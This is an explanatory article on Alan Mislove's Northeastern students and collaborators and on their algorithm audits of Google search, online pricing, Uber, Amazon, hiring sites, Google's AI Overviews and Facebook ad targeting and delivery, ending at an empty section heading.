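# Alan Mislove's students and postdocs and their influence on algorithm auditing

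## Who was in the Northeastern auditing group, and where did its members go?

Alan Mislove is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University who studies how large online systems treat their users. In the early 2010s he began working with two colleagues there, the computer scientist Christo Wilson and the political scientist David Lazer, on ways to test commercial algorithms from the outside, a practice known as algorithm auditing. Together with their students they examined Google Search, Uber, Amazon and other services, and Mislove's own students later concentrated on Facebook's advertising system. Some of the people who learned auditing at Northeastern now lead their own research, and others work for the kind of company that auditors study.

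### What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit is an empirical study that tests a working algorithmic system for harmful behaviour, usually without access to its code. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, used a similar definition to select 62 audits for review, and sorted the harms in them into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, by Mislove's former student Ali (2023), describes how an auditor feeds the system varied inputs, observes the outputs and looks for systematic bias against some group.

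Companies rarely let outsiders read their code, so much of an auditor's work is getting data by other means. *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues at the universities of Michigan and Illinois, is the source of several of the usual names for these methods. In direct scraping, researchers send a service systematic queries and save the answers. In a sock puppet audit, software imitates users with chosen traits and records what the system shows them. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit real people and collect what the system shows them. In a paid-ad audit, researchers buy advertisements as any customer could and use the platform's own reports to learn what kinds of people saw them.

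Buying ads is an example of what Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, call "repurposing", which means using a platform's ordinary functions to test it. They also dropped the older distinction between scraping and sock puppets, since researchers now often need automated browsers for both, and instead distinguished studies by whether they model the behaviour of particular users.

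The methods involve a tradeoff between control and realism. Researchers can make two sock puppets differ in exactly one trait, which makes the cause of any difference in their results fairly clear, but a puppet has little history compared with a person. Recruited users have real histories, but they also differ from one another in many ways at once. Paid ads reach real people, so the experiment also affects those people.

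### How three professors came to it

Mislove did measurement research before he turned to auditing. He took his doctorate at Rice University in 2009 with a thesis on online social networks, under Peter Druschel and Krishna Gummadi, and joined Northeastern that September. The papers listed on his CV from about 2022 move gradually toward auditing. Early ones trace the growth of networks such as Flickr. A 2008 paper detects whether internet providers were blocking BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Its logic is the same as that of a search engine audit, applied to network companies. A 2011 paper compares the privacy settings that Facebook users expected with their actual settings. The first study of personalised search results followed in 2013.

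He continued to work on networks. The CV lists auditing third among four research interests, alongside internet measurement and the certificates that secure web traffic. By July 2026, Mislove described his group's interests as revolving around algorithmic auditing.

Wilson arrived in 2012 from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he had written a thesis on spam and "Sybils", fake identities that let one person pose as many. This was useful preparation for running sock puppets, which requires knowing how to create accounts that pass as real and how platforms catch fake ones. One of the first master's theses that Wilson supervised at Northeastern, in 2014, analysed tools for generating fake social media accounts. The courses he and Mislove taught together in autumn 2013 included a new one on social computing, which drew 12 students.

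Lazer brought the political questions, chiefly whether personalised results shut people into "filter bubbles" of agreeable information, and social science methods for answering them. In a later search experiment, Lazer, Wilson and the doctoral student Ronald Robertson collected participants' search results and also asked about their ideology and their feelings about Donald Trump, information that software alone could not have supplied. Northeastern Global News covered the experiment in *Before Trump’s angry tweet, he should have searched Google for Northeastern’s research*.

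The three professors at first used the name Personalization Research group, and Northeastern University listed Robertson, Anikó Hannák and Piotr Sapieżyński as the rest of the project team. From 2014 to 2018 they shared a National Science Foundation grant of $727,000. According to Northeastern University's *Towards Transparency of Personalization on the Web*, the grant's aims included measuring personalised political content and checking whether financial and health information varied with a user's location and socio-economic status. Wilson was the principal investigator, so the group was not a laboratory that Mislove ran with the other two professors assisting him.

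The collaborators later worked together less closely, on overlapping sets of projects. Northeastern University's *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, the home page of what became the Algorithm Auditing Research Group, lists projects on search, hiring, gig work, pricing and online tracking, but not the Facebook advertising audits, which Mislove ran with Sapieżyński, his own students and outside partners. Wilson held his own $535,000 grant for audit methods from 2016 to 2022. Since 2021, he, Lazer and their colleague David Choffnes have shared a $15.7 million project to build an observatory of online behaviour. Wilson's CV does not list Mislove among that project's investigators.

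### Who advised whom

The table lists the students and the postdoc most closely tied to the audits. Any date in the last column is the date of the page that lists the post, except for Hannák, where it is the start of the job. Wilson was still adding graduates to his list, *Students*, in 2026, but he has left many old entries unchanged. The list still places Hannák at Central European University and describes Sapieżyński as a postdoc. Its entries for Le Chen, Shan Jiang and Robertson could be just as old, so the table marks their posts as undated.

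| Person | Role and years | Adviser | Thesis | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anikó Hannák | PhD, 2010–2016 | Mislove and Lazer | *Personalization in Online Services* | Associate professor, University of Zurich (from September 2025) |
| Piotr Sapieżyński | Postdoc, 2017–2019; research staff since | Mislove (as postdoc) | *From Raw Data to Social Systems* (Technical University of Denmark, 2016) | Assistant research professor, Northeastern (October 2026) |
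| Giridhari Venkatadri | PhD student, 2017–2020 | Mislove | Title not listed | Meta (July 2026) |
| Muhammad Ali | PhD, 2018–2023 | Mislove; Wilson as co-adviser on one CV | *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* | Amazon (July 2026) |
| Levi Kaplan | PhD student | Mislove | In progress | Northeastern (July 2026) |
| Nicole Gerzon | PhD student | Mislove | In progress | Northeastern (July 2026) |
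| Le Chen | PhD, 2012–2017 | Wilson | *Measuring Algorithms in Online Marketplaces* | Facebook (undated) |
| Ronald Robertson | PhD, 2016–2021 | Wilson and Lazer | *An Interdisciplinary Examination of Partisanship in Web Search* | Postdoc, Stanford Internet Observatory (undated) |
| Shan Jiang | PhD, 2016–2021 | Wilson | *Measuring the Misinformation Ecosystem* | Facebook (undated) |
| Avijit Ghosh | PhD, 2018 or 2019 to 2023 | Wilson; Mislove as co-adviser on one CV | *Algorithmic Fairness in the Real World* | None listed |

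Chen is the member most easily mistaken for one of Mislove's students. Chen was first author of papers on Uber's surge pricing and Amazon's marketplace that Mislove co-wrote, but Wilson was Chen's adviser, and Mislove has never listed Chen among his own students. Chen's thesis, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces*, also proposes two fairer ways of ranking job candidates. Wilson also advised Jiang, though Mislove co-wrote a ridesharing paper with Jiang and sat on Jiang's thesis committee.

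Mislove and Wilson list Ghosh differently. Mislove's CV from about 2022 lists Ghosh as a joint student with Wilson from August 2018, but Mislove's current page doesn't include Ghosh. Wilson's CV lists Ghosh from 2019 and names no co-adviser. Judging by the publications, Ghosh probably began under both and finished under Wilson, though neither professor says so. Ghosh's first paper from Northeastern, in 2019, was with Venkatadri and Mislove, on how political advertisers target Facebook users. The later papers are with Wilson and without Mislove, except for a 2021 audit of hiring software that both professors worked on.

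The same CV also lists Ali as a joint student, but Ali's thesis points mainly to Mislove as the adviser. Mislove chaired the committee, and Ali thanks him as "my advisor" and Wilson as a committee member. Ali also calls Sapieżyński an informal adviser who contributed to nearly every analysis. Wilson does not list Ali as a student.

Hannák had two full advisers, Mislove and Lazer, though short accounts tend to leave one out. Hannák names both in *Prof. Dr. Anikó Hannák*, but UZH News, the University of Zurich's own outlet, placed the doctoral work in Lazer's laboratory.

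Recruits often came through older collaborations. Ali had taken a master's degree in Germany, where he belonged to the research group of Gummadi, Mislove's former adviser, and had co-written a paper with Mislove about discriminatory ad targeting before starting at Northeastern. Sapieżyński's doctoral adviser in Denmark, Sune Lehmann, had been writing papers with Mislove about Twitter since 2011. Sapieżyński helped with the 2013 search study four years before he started his postdoc at Northeastern, where he has stayed ever since. According to Northeastern University's *Piotr Sapiezynski*, he works with both Mislove and Wilson. Kaplan was a PhD candidate by October 2022, when Northeastern Global News (2022) reported on a Facebook study that Kaplan co-wrote with Mislove and Sapieżyński.

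Undergraduates also did substantial work. Gary Soeller co-authored the 2014 paper on online price discrimination, then led a study of how map services redraw disputed borders for different viewers. Chloe Kliman-Silver, a Brown University student whom Mislove and Wilson supervised jointly, was first author of the 2015 paper on location and search results.

Many of Mislove's advisees had little or nothing to do with auditing, so counting them in an auditing "school" would overstate its size. Taejoong Chung, a postdoc from 2015 to 2018, worked on web certificates and the security of internet addressing. Bimal Viswanath, who finished in 2016 under Mislove and Gummadi, worked on fake accounts and anomalous behaviour in social networks. Both are now at Virginia Tech.

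### Universities and audited companies

Mislove's page lists nine former advisees, four at universities or research institutes and five in industry. Of the four academics, only Hannák has focused mainly on auditing, so Mislove's own group has produced few academic auditors: Hannák, now a professor in Zurich, and Sapieżyński, at Northeastern. Wilson's group has produced more auditors in recent years. Three of his students finished in 2026 with theses on web search, platform design or platform power, and Hannák was the lead adviser of one of them, Desheng Hu.

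Among those who went into industry, Venkatadri joined Meta, Chen and Jiang joined Facebook, and Ali joined Amazon after a postdoc at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI. These moves don't show that auditors are changing the platforms from within, or that the platforms are buying off their critics. The lists that record these jobs don't describe the work involved, and large technology companies hire many computer science PhDs for reasons unrelated to their thesis topics. Chen had audited Uber and Amazon, and Ali had audited Facebook, so of the four, only Venkatadri joined a company whose systems his own published audits had tested.

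Venkatadri had a tie to Facebook before he took the job. Facebook Research lists him as a 2019 fellow, when he was a doctoral student working on the privacy of online advertising platforms. He had already published on privacy risks in Facebook's ad targeting by then, and in 2020 he and Mislove published another critical paper, on how advertisers could discriminate by combining targeting options. This work counts against the possible objection that the fellowship was a conflict of interest. He had also said, in Northeastern University's *Giridhari Venkatadri*, that he wanted to help design an advertising platform that would withstand attacks on users' privacy, whether at a university or a company. His later job does not undermine earlier findings that other people can check. The more likely harm is that a trained outside auditor stops publishing outside audits.

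Mislove spent most of 2023 and 2024 at the White House as Deputy United States Chief Technology Officer for Privacy, and he has also served as a senior privacy expert at the Federal Trade Commission. He has since returned to Northeastern, where he is a senior associate dean.

### Hannák in Zurich

Hannák was an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business before moving to Zurich. Complexity Science Hub's *Aniko Hannak* dates the move to autumn 2019, while UZH News dates it to the start of 2020. The University of Zurich made her associate professor of social computing on 1 September 2025, according to its *Promotion of Prof. Anikó Hannák*.

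Hannák's Social Computing Group continues the Northeastern practice of testing platforms and also works on remedies. The University of Zurich says the group aims to uncover problems caused by large algorithmic systems and to propose mitigation strategies and policy. Some of its work is not auditing, such as a 2022 paper by Joachim Baumann, Hannák and Christoph Heitz on how to build a decision rule that meets a fairness constraint. The group still has close ties to Boston. In 2026 Hu, Hannák, Wilson and others published an audit of the AI-written summaries and featured snippets that Google shows for questions about pregnancy and baby care.

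Hannák writes that in her doctoral work she "created a methodology called Algorithmic Auditing". This is an overstatement if she means she invented it alone. She was first author of the 2013 search study, an early work in the field, but it had six other authors, and Bandy credits Sandvig and colleagues with the field's first methodological overview.

She has also helped write standards for auditing. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, made her vice chair of its panel on AI auditing, according to IPIE's *Anikó Hannák*. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun of Simon Fraser University led the panel. It had 16 members from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, according to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025). The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) lists both Wilson and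 Sandvig as participants. Two of the 16 members, Wilson and former student Hannák, thus came from Northeastern.

The panel deliberated for nine months and called for independent, well-qualified auditors, attention to effects outside rich countries, and publication of the results. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also calls for full access to a system's documentation, data and models. Hannák and Wilson had built their careers on audits done without such access. The framework is advice to governments and companies and does not require any company to open its systems.

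## What did the audits of search engines, prices and online marketplaces find?

The Northeastern researchers began with Google Search and then applied similar methods to shops, travel sites, Uber, Amazon and job sites. They found clear cases of personalised results and prices, though the effects were often smaller than people had feared. It was hard to separate differences caused by who the user was from differences that would have appeared anyway. Google, Uber and Amazon have all changed their systems since, so the figures from these early audits no longer describe the current ones.

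### Separating personalisation from noise

Two people who search Google for the same phrase may get different results because Google has personalized them, but there are other possible causes. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) listed several in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of their 2013 paper. Google constantly updates its index, so the same search can return different results a little later. It runs many data centres, whose copies of the index don't always match. It also runs A/B tests, in which it alters some users' results to see whether they click more.

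Even a user's previous search can change the results of the next one. When the team searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters" from Boston, Google listed the clothing chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

The team removed as much of this noise as they could. They ran identical searches at the same moment, sent them all to the same Google address and waited 11 minutes before the next search. They couldn't switch off Google's A/B tests, so they measured the remaining noise by running the same searches at the same time from two accounts with identical settings and history. Any difference between the two accounts' results had to be noise.

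To find out how much personalisation real people experienced, the team recruited 200 Google users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through a server that the team controlled. As each search came through, the server repeated it from two control accounts with almost no history, which gave the team three pages of results to compare.

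Suppose the team compares 100 positions in the results. The two controls' results differ from each other at 8 positions, and the real user's results differ from a control's at 20. Noise alone would explain about 8 of those 20 differences, so the estimate of personalisation is 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points. This is an overall rate, and the method can't show which of the 20 differences came from personalisation.

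The actual gap on Google was 11.7 percentage points, averaged across all positions on the page. For 100 Bing users, it was 15.8 points. The paper shortens the Google figure to "11.7% of search results", which is easy to misread as the share of links that a user never sees. Pages were compared position by position, so one new link near the top could push others down and count as several differences.

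The figure may also be too low. The team's server could only use the unencrypted version of Google, which switched off some kinds of personalisation, and it made every participant appear to search from the same internet address.

### Location mattered more than history

To find out which traits caused the differences, the team created sock puppet accounts. Each trait was tested with one account per value, plus a duplicate as a control. The gender test, for example, used one "male", one "other" and two "female" accounts. Every account searched for the same 120 terms each day for 30 days.

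Only logging in and being in a different place measurably changed Google's results. Logging in mostly changed the order of the links, while location slightly changed which links appeared. The team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of links that two pages share by the number of distinct links across both pages. Two pages of ten links that differ in one link share 9 of 11 distinct links, a score of 0.82. Result pages for accounts in different states averaged 0.91.

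Browser, operating system, age and gender had no measurable effect. More surprisingly, neither had the accounts' past searches, clicks or browsing. In one test, each account ran 24 news searches a day for a month and always clicked on the same news site when it appeared. The site ranked no higher for that account than for a control account that clicked on nothing.

These results gave little support to the fear of filter bubbles. Political searches were among the most personalised, but when the researchers examined the most personalised results by hand, most of the changes on Google were related to location. The evidence against filter bubbles is limited, though, because a month of artificial clicking is a poor substitute for years of real use. The researchers said they could detect only the kinds of personalisation they had tested for and could not rule out others. They also compared links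 without checking whether the pages contained different information.

Location could still matter politically, because where people live is related to their race, income and party. For *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues sent chosen GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google. They ran 240 queries from 59 places: 22 US states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts within one of those counties, Cuyahoga. They again ran every query twice to measure noise.

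For local searches such as "airport" or "school", between 18% and 34% of results varied with location, and the differences grew with distance. Embedded maps accounted for only about a quarter of these differences. Results for politicians and controversial topics varied barely more than the noise.

Some voting districts received similar results, so the team checked whether any of 25 demographic features, including income and ethnic composition, explained the similarity. None did, and the team concluded that Google did not appear to use demographics in this way. Fifteen districts in one county are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, since a weak relationship would be easy to miss.

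Members of the group later studied political searches more directly, without Mislove. In 2018 Robertson, Lazer and Wilson audited Google's political results in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. In 2023 the same three and other colleagues published a larger study in *Nature* of people's ordinary searching during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. They recorded the links Google showed participants and the links participants followed. In both years, the links people followed led to news sources that matched their politics, and to unreliable ones, more often than the links Google showed them did.

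This suggests that users' own choices are the main cause of partisan reading through Google. It does not show what the same people would have read if Google had ranked its results differently.

### Who paid more online

In the shopping audit, the researchers looked for price discrimination and price steering. Price discrimination means showing people different prices for the same item. Price steering means changing the products or their order so that some people see more expensive items first. For *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), Mikians and colleagues had already asked internet users to help find suspicious prices, and had found prices that varied consistently between locations.

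*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, by Hannák, Soeller and colleagues, added duplicate controls in 2014. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether a site charges Firefox users more than Safari users. One search from each browser isn't enough, because an unrelated test on the site might cause any difference in price. A second Firefox search at the same moment shows how often two Firefox users would see different prices anyway.

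The team tested ten large retailers and six travel sites with 300 recruited users and found some form of personalisation on nine of the 16. Most sites showed different prices for fewer than 0.5% of products, but the gaps could be large. One participant saw a hotel at $633 that both controls could book for $565.

The researchers then used sock puppets to look for causes, and found explanations on seven sites. They measured steering by scoring each page on how close its order came to listing the most expensive products first.

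| Site | What changed the results | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | Lower "members only" prices; on Cheaptickets, about 5% of hotels were $12 cheaper on average |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random test group | Some groups saw more expensive hotels near the top |
| Travelocity | Browsing on an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were roughly $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Browsing on a phone | More expensive products; on Android, about 6% of prices also differed, by 41 cents on average |
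| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | A different order, unrelated to price |

The researchers noticed Expedia's tests because their controls failed. Two identical puppets never received the same results, yet each matched other puppets that had nothing obvious in common with it. The researchers suspected that Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to groups and storing the assignment in a cookie, a small file in the browser. As they expected, a puppet that deleted its cookies after every search moved from group to group.

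The Google study had treated A/B tests as noise. This study counted them as personalisation because the results depended on data stored in the user's browser. That is a loose use of the word, since customers were assigned to groups at random, but some were still steered towards more expensive hotels.

Expedia confirmed that it ran these tests. It denied price discrimination on rental cars but could not explain why the data from real users had shown some. Orbitz confirmed its member discounts but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed the term.

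The design left several gaps. The researchers excluded Amazon because so many different merchants sell there, and they held location constant. They couldn't build purchase histories at ordinary shops without buying and returning goods. They also never found out why real users saw different results at Newegg and Sears.

### Uber's surge prices and Amazon's sellers

*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015) examined how Uber set prices for everyone in an area. When demand was high, Uber multiplied its fares by a "surge" factor, which it said would bring out more drivers and discourage some passengers. The researchers wrote software that imitated 43 copies of the passenger app and spread them across midtown Manhattan for two weeks, then downtown San Francisco for another two. Every five seconds, each copy received the current surge factor, the waiting time and the positions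 of the eight nearest cars.

The team counted the cars they saw on the map as supply. They used the number of cars that disappeared from it as an upper limit on completed bookings, since a driver who disappeared might have picked up a passenger or gone offline. To check the method, they replayed public records of New York taxi rides from 2013 through a simulated version of the app, and captured 97% of the taxis and 95% of the disappearances.

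Uber's surge pricing was active 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% in San Francisco. Uber divided each city into areas and updated each area's price every five minutes. Neighbouring areas could have very different prices, so between 10% and 20% of the time, a passenger near Times Square could have found a cheaper ride by walking to the next area.

Running many identical copies of the app also exposed a fault. From April 2015, a copy occasionally received the previous surge factor for 20 to 30 seconds while others in the same area received the current one. Uber's engineers confirmed that this was a bug and began fixing it.

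The evidence on whether surge prices worked is mixed. In all six areas that the team could analyse, higher prices coincided with fewer bookings and slightly more new cars. Among drivers already on the road, more entered the surging area in three cases and fewer in the other three. The team called this result inconclusive in its 2015 paper.

Chen and Wilson, who had both worked on the study, made a stronger claim in 2017. They wrote in *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild* that drivers were 13% less likely to enter a surging area and that the system did not seem effective at motivating them. The earlier wording is safer because the team could not follow individual drivers over time or count passengers who wanted a ride and failed to get one, and because heavy traffic could both raise prices and keep drivers away.

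The 2016 Amazon study, by the same three researchers, covered two kinds of algorithm. One is Amazon's own, which chooses among merchants offering the same product and places one in the "Buy Box", the default offer that a customer gets by pressing the main purchase button. Chen and Wilson cite an industry estimate that about 80% of Amazon purchases go through the Buy Box. The other is software that merchants can use to adjust their prices automatically. The team recorded the offers for 1,000 best-selling products every 25 minutes over roughly four months in 2014 and 2015.

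They trained a statistical model to predict which merchant would win the Buy Box. It was right 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for picking the cheapest offer. Price carried the most weight in the model, and customer feedback also mattered. A model can predict well without working the way Amazon's algorithm does, so these weights are only indirect evidence of how the algorithm weighs each factor.

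To find automated sellers, the researchers looked for merchants whose prices closely followed a benchmark, such as the lowest price on offer. Only 2.4% of sellers fitted the pattern, but they sold 51% of the products. Most kept their prices within a dollar above the lowest, and they still won the Buy Box more often than other sellers. Chen and Wilson took this as clear proof that automation gives sellers an advantage. But sellers who automate may also have better ratings or faster delivery, and the reported comparison does not separate the effects of these from the effect of the software.

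Such software has since become an ordinary product. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes tools that let merchants choose from ready-made strategies. One supplier, BQool, offers five rule-based options. Another, Aura, warns that aggressive undercutting can start a "race to the bottom". Amazon offers its own rule for setting a price relative to the lowest competing price.

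### Rankings of workers and job candidates

Workers who rank lower in an online marketplace's search results can lose work. In 2017 Hannák, Mislove, Wilson and colleagues at other institutions published a study of TaskRabbit, where customers hire people for jobs such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr, which sells mostly digital services. They collected about 13,500 worker profiles and compared reviews, ratings and search positions by the workers' perceived race and gender.

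Workers' perceived gender and race were related to how customers evaluated them on both TaskRabbit and Fiverr. On TaskRabbit, they were also related to workers' positions in search results, although the groups that ranked lower differed from city to city.

Such a pattern does not show whether the algorithm uses race or gender. If a site ranks workers only by their number of good reviews, and customers give Black workers fewer good reviews for the same work, those workers will rank lower even though the software has no information about race. Workers are harmed in either case, but the remedy differs. Removing race from the software's inputs would not help here, but changing how reviews count might.

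In 2018, Chen, Hannák, Wilson and Ruijun Ma studied the résumé search engines that recruiters use on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They gathered results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. Women ranked slightly lower than men with similar visible qualifications.

The researchers then ran controlled tests and found that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender directly. The gap therefore had to come from something else that differed between the men's and women's profiles. The researchers could not tell from their data what it was or how many women lost interviews as a result.

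### From personalised results to AI answers

The early search audits tested whether different people saw different results. Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its results, and the newer audits check whether these summaries give readers good answers.

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), including Hannák and Wilson, tested 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. They ran the searches in April 2025 without logging in, to avoid personalised results. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions. On 322 pages it appeared with a featured snippet, a passage that Google extracts from a single website, so the researchers could compare Google's two answers to the same question.

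The two answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases, but only 1.8% of the pairs flatly contradicted each other, such as "safe" against "unsafe". Most of the other inconsistent pairs gave different numbers or attached different conditions to their advice. These differences can still matter to a parent asking when a baby may safely eat something. The comparison could not show which answer was wrong.

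Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets included a suggestion to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for which questions need this advice, so the right figure is unknown, though surely below 100%. They also tested whether Google's answers leaned toward what a question seemed to imply, by asking whether something was "safe" and then whether it was "unsafe". They found no evidence that the wording swayed the answers.

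The page code also contained 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. These were less relevant than the visible ones and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google was evidently filtering its summaries using rules that the auditors could not see.

Other researchers have since widened the work. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that at least half of the pages cited in the summaries carry display advertising, so their publishers stand to lose income when people read only the summary. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites the baby care audit and extends the testing to 3,611 health questions. Physicians wrote grading criteria for each question, so answers can be checked for medical soundness as well as for agreement with another answer on the page.

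## How did the audits of Facebook advertising work, and what followed from them?

Race or sex can affect who sees a Facebook ad in two stages. The advertiser chooses who may see the ad (ad targeting), and then Facebook chooses who in that audience sees it (ad delivery). Mislove, his students and their partners audited both stages and showed that advertisers could exclude a group without using any setting that named it, and that Facebook's software skewed the delivery of job and housing ads even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. Two US government cases later dealt with practices the group had measured, though the housing case began before the main study came out.

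### Excluding a group without naming it

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", Facebook's label for people interested in content about an ethnic community. Facebook then barred advertisers from using the label for housing, job and financial ads. In *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018), Speicher, Ali, Venkatadri, Mislove and colleagues tested whether removing such labels was enough to prevent discrimination.

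The researchers proposed judging an ad by the audience it targets, regardless of which settings the advertiser used to select that audience. Their measure, the representation ratio, is the percentage of relevant users with a trait whom the advertiser targets, divided by the same percentage for relevant users without it. Suppose a job ad is relevant to 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users, and the advertiser's settings select 100 of the Black users and 500 of the white users. The ratio is 10% ÷ 50% = 0.2, so a Black user is one-fifth as likely as a white user to be eligible for the ad. The researchers suggested treating a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as discriminatory, following a rule of thumb used in US discrimination cases.

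An advertiser could get such a ratio in several ways, including by uploading a list of people. The team took public voter records from North Carolina, which include race, and gave Facebook the contact details of 10,000 Black voters. About 6,300 were active users whom an ad could reach, and Facebook estimated that 82.5% of them were in its African American category. By comparison, Black people made up 22% of the state's voters. Facebook never received the voters' race, so it would have had trouble noticing that an advertiser had selected them by race.

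Advertisers could also use interests and opinions as stand-ins for race. Targeting people whom Facebook classed as "very conservative" gave a representation ratio of 0.18 for Black users in North Carolina. Facebook classified 89% of people interested in the website BlackNews.com as African American, compared with 16% of its US users. A third method, the "lookalike" audience, let an advertiser upload a small list of people and have Facebook find many more like them.

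The team built these audiences but did not show them any ads. The study therefore showed what a malicious advertiser could do, but the team did not estimate how many did it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2018), an advocacy group, cited the study that August in comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

### Phone numbers and data brokers

Venkatadri's studies looked at the personal data behind this kind of targeting. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting*, by Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, examined the feature that lets advertisers upload contact details. It showed that an advertiser could work out a particular user's personal information by watching changes in Facebook's audience size estimates.

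In *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues used those estimates to test where Facebook got its contact details. They obtained a new phone number and checked that advertisers could not reach anyone with it. They then gave it to Facebook for only one purpose, such as two-factor authentication, in which a site texts a code to confirm a login. Over the next month they repeatedly checked whether advertisers could use the number. Facebook rounded its estimates and added noise, so the team uploaded many lists padded with fake numbers and compared the results. Once a number became usable, they bought an ad aimed at it and confirmed that the ad reached their test account.

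Facebook used contact details from five of the seven sources the researchers tested. These included phone numbers given for two-factor authentication and numbers in address books that a user's friends had uploaded. The strictest privacy settings made no difference. When the researchers reported that outsiders could test a number in this way, Facebook replied that this was not a security vulnerability.

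*Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2019) examined data brokers, companies that collect and sell records of people's income, purchases and households. Facebook had linked over 90% of its US accounts to brokers' data but did not show users what the brokers had supplied. The researchers therefore aimed each ad at a single broker attribute, so that anyone who saw the ad must have that attribute on file. The 183 people they recruited rated 1,432 attributes and judged about 40% of them "not at all accurate", including 56% of those about investments. The audit did not cause Facebook to end its broker partnerships, which it had already done in October 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over harvested user data.

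### How the ad delivery study worked

The group's best-known audit is *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). Ali and Sapieżyński contributed equally, and their co-authors were Mislove, Aleksandra Korolova of the University of Southern California, and Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a non-profit group. The team credited the idea to early experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, so it came from outside Northeastern.

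Facebook holds an automated auction each time it has space to show someone an ad. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also scores how likely people are to respond to the ad and how relevant it is to that user. Delivery can therefore become skewed either because other advertisers bid more for some groups, making those groups expensive to reach, or because Facebook predicts that an ad suits one group better than another.

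The researchers ran the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50 to test how budget affected who saw it. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This was consistent with an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to show them ads.

They then held the budget constant and changed the content, running ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics at the same time, to equivalent audiences, without targeting by sex. The bodybuilding ad reached over 75% men and the cosmetics ad over 90% women. Removing the text and headline made little difference, but replacing the pictures with blank squares eliminated most of the gap.

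Two results suggested that users had not created the skew by clicking on some ads and ignoring others. The skew appeared as soon as the ads started running, and when the researchers swapped the pictures partway through, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not noticeably changed.

The researchers also made pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data remained in the file. In a test open to all US adults, ads with invisible "masculine" pictures reached significantly more men than ads with invisible "feminine" ones, roughly 60% against 45%. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

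Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the team inferred race from location. They built an audience of white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington areas of North Carolina and Black voters from areas around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville. If Facebook reported a view in Raleigh, the viewer was probably white. For the housing ads, they repeated the experiment with the races swapped between the areas, in case people in Charlotte and Raleigh had different tastes in property. About 10% of the ads reached people outside these areas, and the team could not infer those viewers' race.

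### Skew in job and housing ads

The full set of experiments cost over $8,500. In the most important ones, the researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each, and linked the ads to real listings. All the ads ran at once, with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

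Skew in the housing ads is best measured by comparing two housing ads that ran under the same conditions. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was an estimated 27% white, while an ad for cheap houses to buy reached one that was 49% white, a difference of 22 percentage points. Even if the target audience was half white, the 27% figure alone doesn't show that the rental ad's content caused a skew, because an ad that simply linked to Google reached a similar audience. Black users on the list may have been easier to match to accounts, or more active that day.

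Because the ads ran together, they faced the same competition from other advertisers, and only their content and the linked page could explain the gap. Ali and colleagues could not tell which feature of a housing ad mattered, or whether their results would hold for all lumber ads on Facebook. They also avoided calling every skew discrimination. A cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break the law. US law does, however, prohibit discrimination in job and housing ads.

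### What the follow-up studies added

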